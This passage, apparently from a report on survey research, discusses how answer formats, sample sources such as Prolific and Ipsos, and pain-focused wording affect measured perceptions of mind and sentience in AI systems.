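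Results on robot minds depend on the answer options in the same way. If Thellman and colleagues had allowed only "yes" or "no", the agnostic respondents would have had to choose one. Between 5 and 29 percent of respondents could then have said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, and between 18 and 48 percent that robots can have them.

A numerical scale doesn't force people to choose between yes and no, but its answers can be ambiguous. Someone who rates ChatGPT's consciousness at 6 out of 100 may mean that it has very faint experience, or that there is a small chance it is fully conscious. Thellman and colleagues note that yes-or-no questions at least avoid the disputed assumption that having a mind is a matter of degree.

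These problems mainly weaken claims about how many people see a mind in AI, and comparisons between studies that use different scales. They affect comparisons on a single scale less. The same people, using the same scale, gave ChatGPT an average rating of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and the choice of scale alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

### Who answers the survey

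For the 2024 AIMS survey, the Sentience Institute recruited one sample through Ipsos and other panels and a second through Prolific. The Ipsos sample matched the US population on education and income as well as age, sex, region and ethnicity. Pauketat and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the samples on 82 percent of the items. With more than 1,000 people in each sample, even small differences can be significant, so their size is more informative. Average perceived mind was 45.6 in the Ipsos sample and 40.6 in the Prolific sample. Support for banning the development of sentient AI was 66 percent and 57 percent, respectively.

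Adjusting for the ways in which Prolific users are unusual, such as their greater exposure to AI, would widen the gap between the two groups from 5 points to about 7. People with more exposure to AI tended to see more mind in it, so the Prolific sample's measured characteristics should have raised its average by about 2 points. Its average was instead 5 points lower, so the groups also differ in some way that the researchers didn't measure.

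This weakens conclusions about how much mind Americans perceive in AI systems, because the central survey, the 26-entity study and many others recruited participants through Prolific. The true level may be somewhat higher than these studies suggest. Experiments such as those on Corion are less affected, since the researchers randomly assigned people from the same pool to different descriptions. The central survey's comparisons between the public and AI researchers are more affected, because only the public sample came from Prolific. The two groups gave similar forecasts for subjective experience, but those forecasts might differ more with a different public sample.

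Other differences between surveys can matter more than sampling. In the central survey, 31 percent of the public agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, and 41 percent disagreed. About six months later, AIMS found 57 percent support for a ban among people from the same platform. This 26-point difference is nearly three times the gap between the Ipsos and Prolific samples. The questions were not identical, and AIMS excluded people with no opinion from its percentages.

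### Pain and suffering in the question

How survey writers describe experience can also change the answers. In the central survey, some people in each group said that AI systems will never have subjective experience. Nearly twice as many in each group said that AI systems will never have good or bad experiences, such as pleasure or pain. Later in the survey, a third of AI researchers said that AI systems able to suffer could never become a reality.

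Dreksler and colleagues suggest that stressing pain, suffering and emotion makes people more sceptical. They note that researchers gave lower probabilities for AI that suffers than for AI with subjective experience, even though the definition of subjective experience already mentioned pain.

Some of this scepticism may reflect good reasoning rather than framing, since a machine could have experiences without being able to suffer. To isolate the effect of framing, researchers could define subjective experience with examples of seeing and hearing for a random half of respondents, and with examples of pleasure and pain for the other half, then ask everyone the same question. Until someone does this, the forecasts of 60 and 70 percent for 2100 are best treated as answers to a question that used one definition.

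Changing a question's format doesn't always change the answers. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to give probabilities for fixed dates and others to give dates for fixed probabilities, and found no significant difference in the median forecasts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the same change had doubled the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence.

A survey writer who mentions pain to make the moral stakes clear may also make respondents doubt that a machine could have the capacity in question. This is a particular problem for studies of how people would treat AI systems, because both AI researchers and the public rated experience and emotions above intelligence as contributors to deserving moral consideration. On a scale from 0 to 4, AI researchers rated the capacity for positive and negative experience at 2.93, emotions at 2.96 and intelligence at 1.58. The public's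 ratings were closer together, at 2.76, 2.80 and 2.35.

For requirement judgements, a bias that affects every task equally would change the percentages but not the order. If a different sample or definition added 8 points to both the public's 33 percent for campaigning and its 20 percent for accumulating wealth, campaigning would still come first, with 41 percent to 28. A definition that emphasised perception might affect the two tasks unequally, for example if people think that an investor has to see a price chart but a strategist only has to plan. People may also understand "require" differently from one task to another. An uneven bias would reverse the order only if it raised the figure for wealth by over 13 points more than it raised the figure for campaigning, but a much smaller one could make the 13-point gap misleading.
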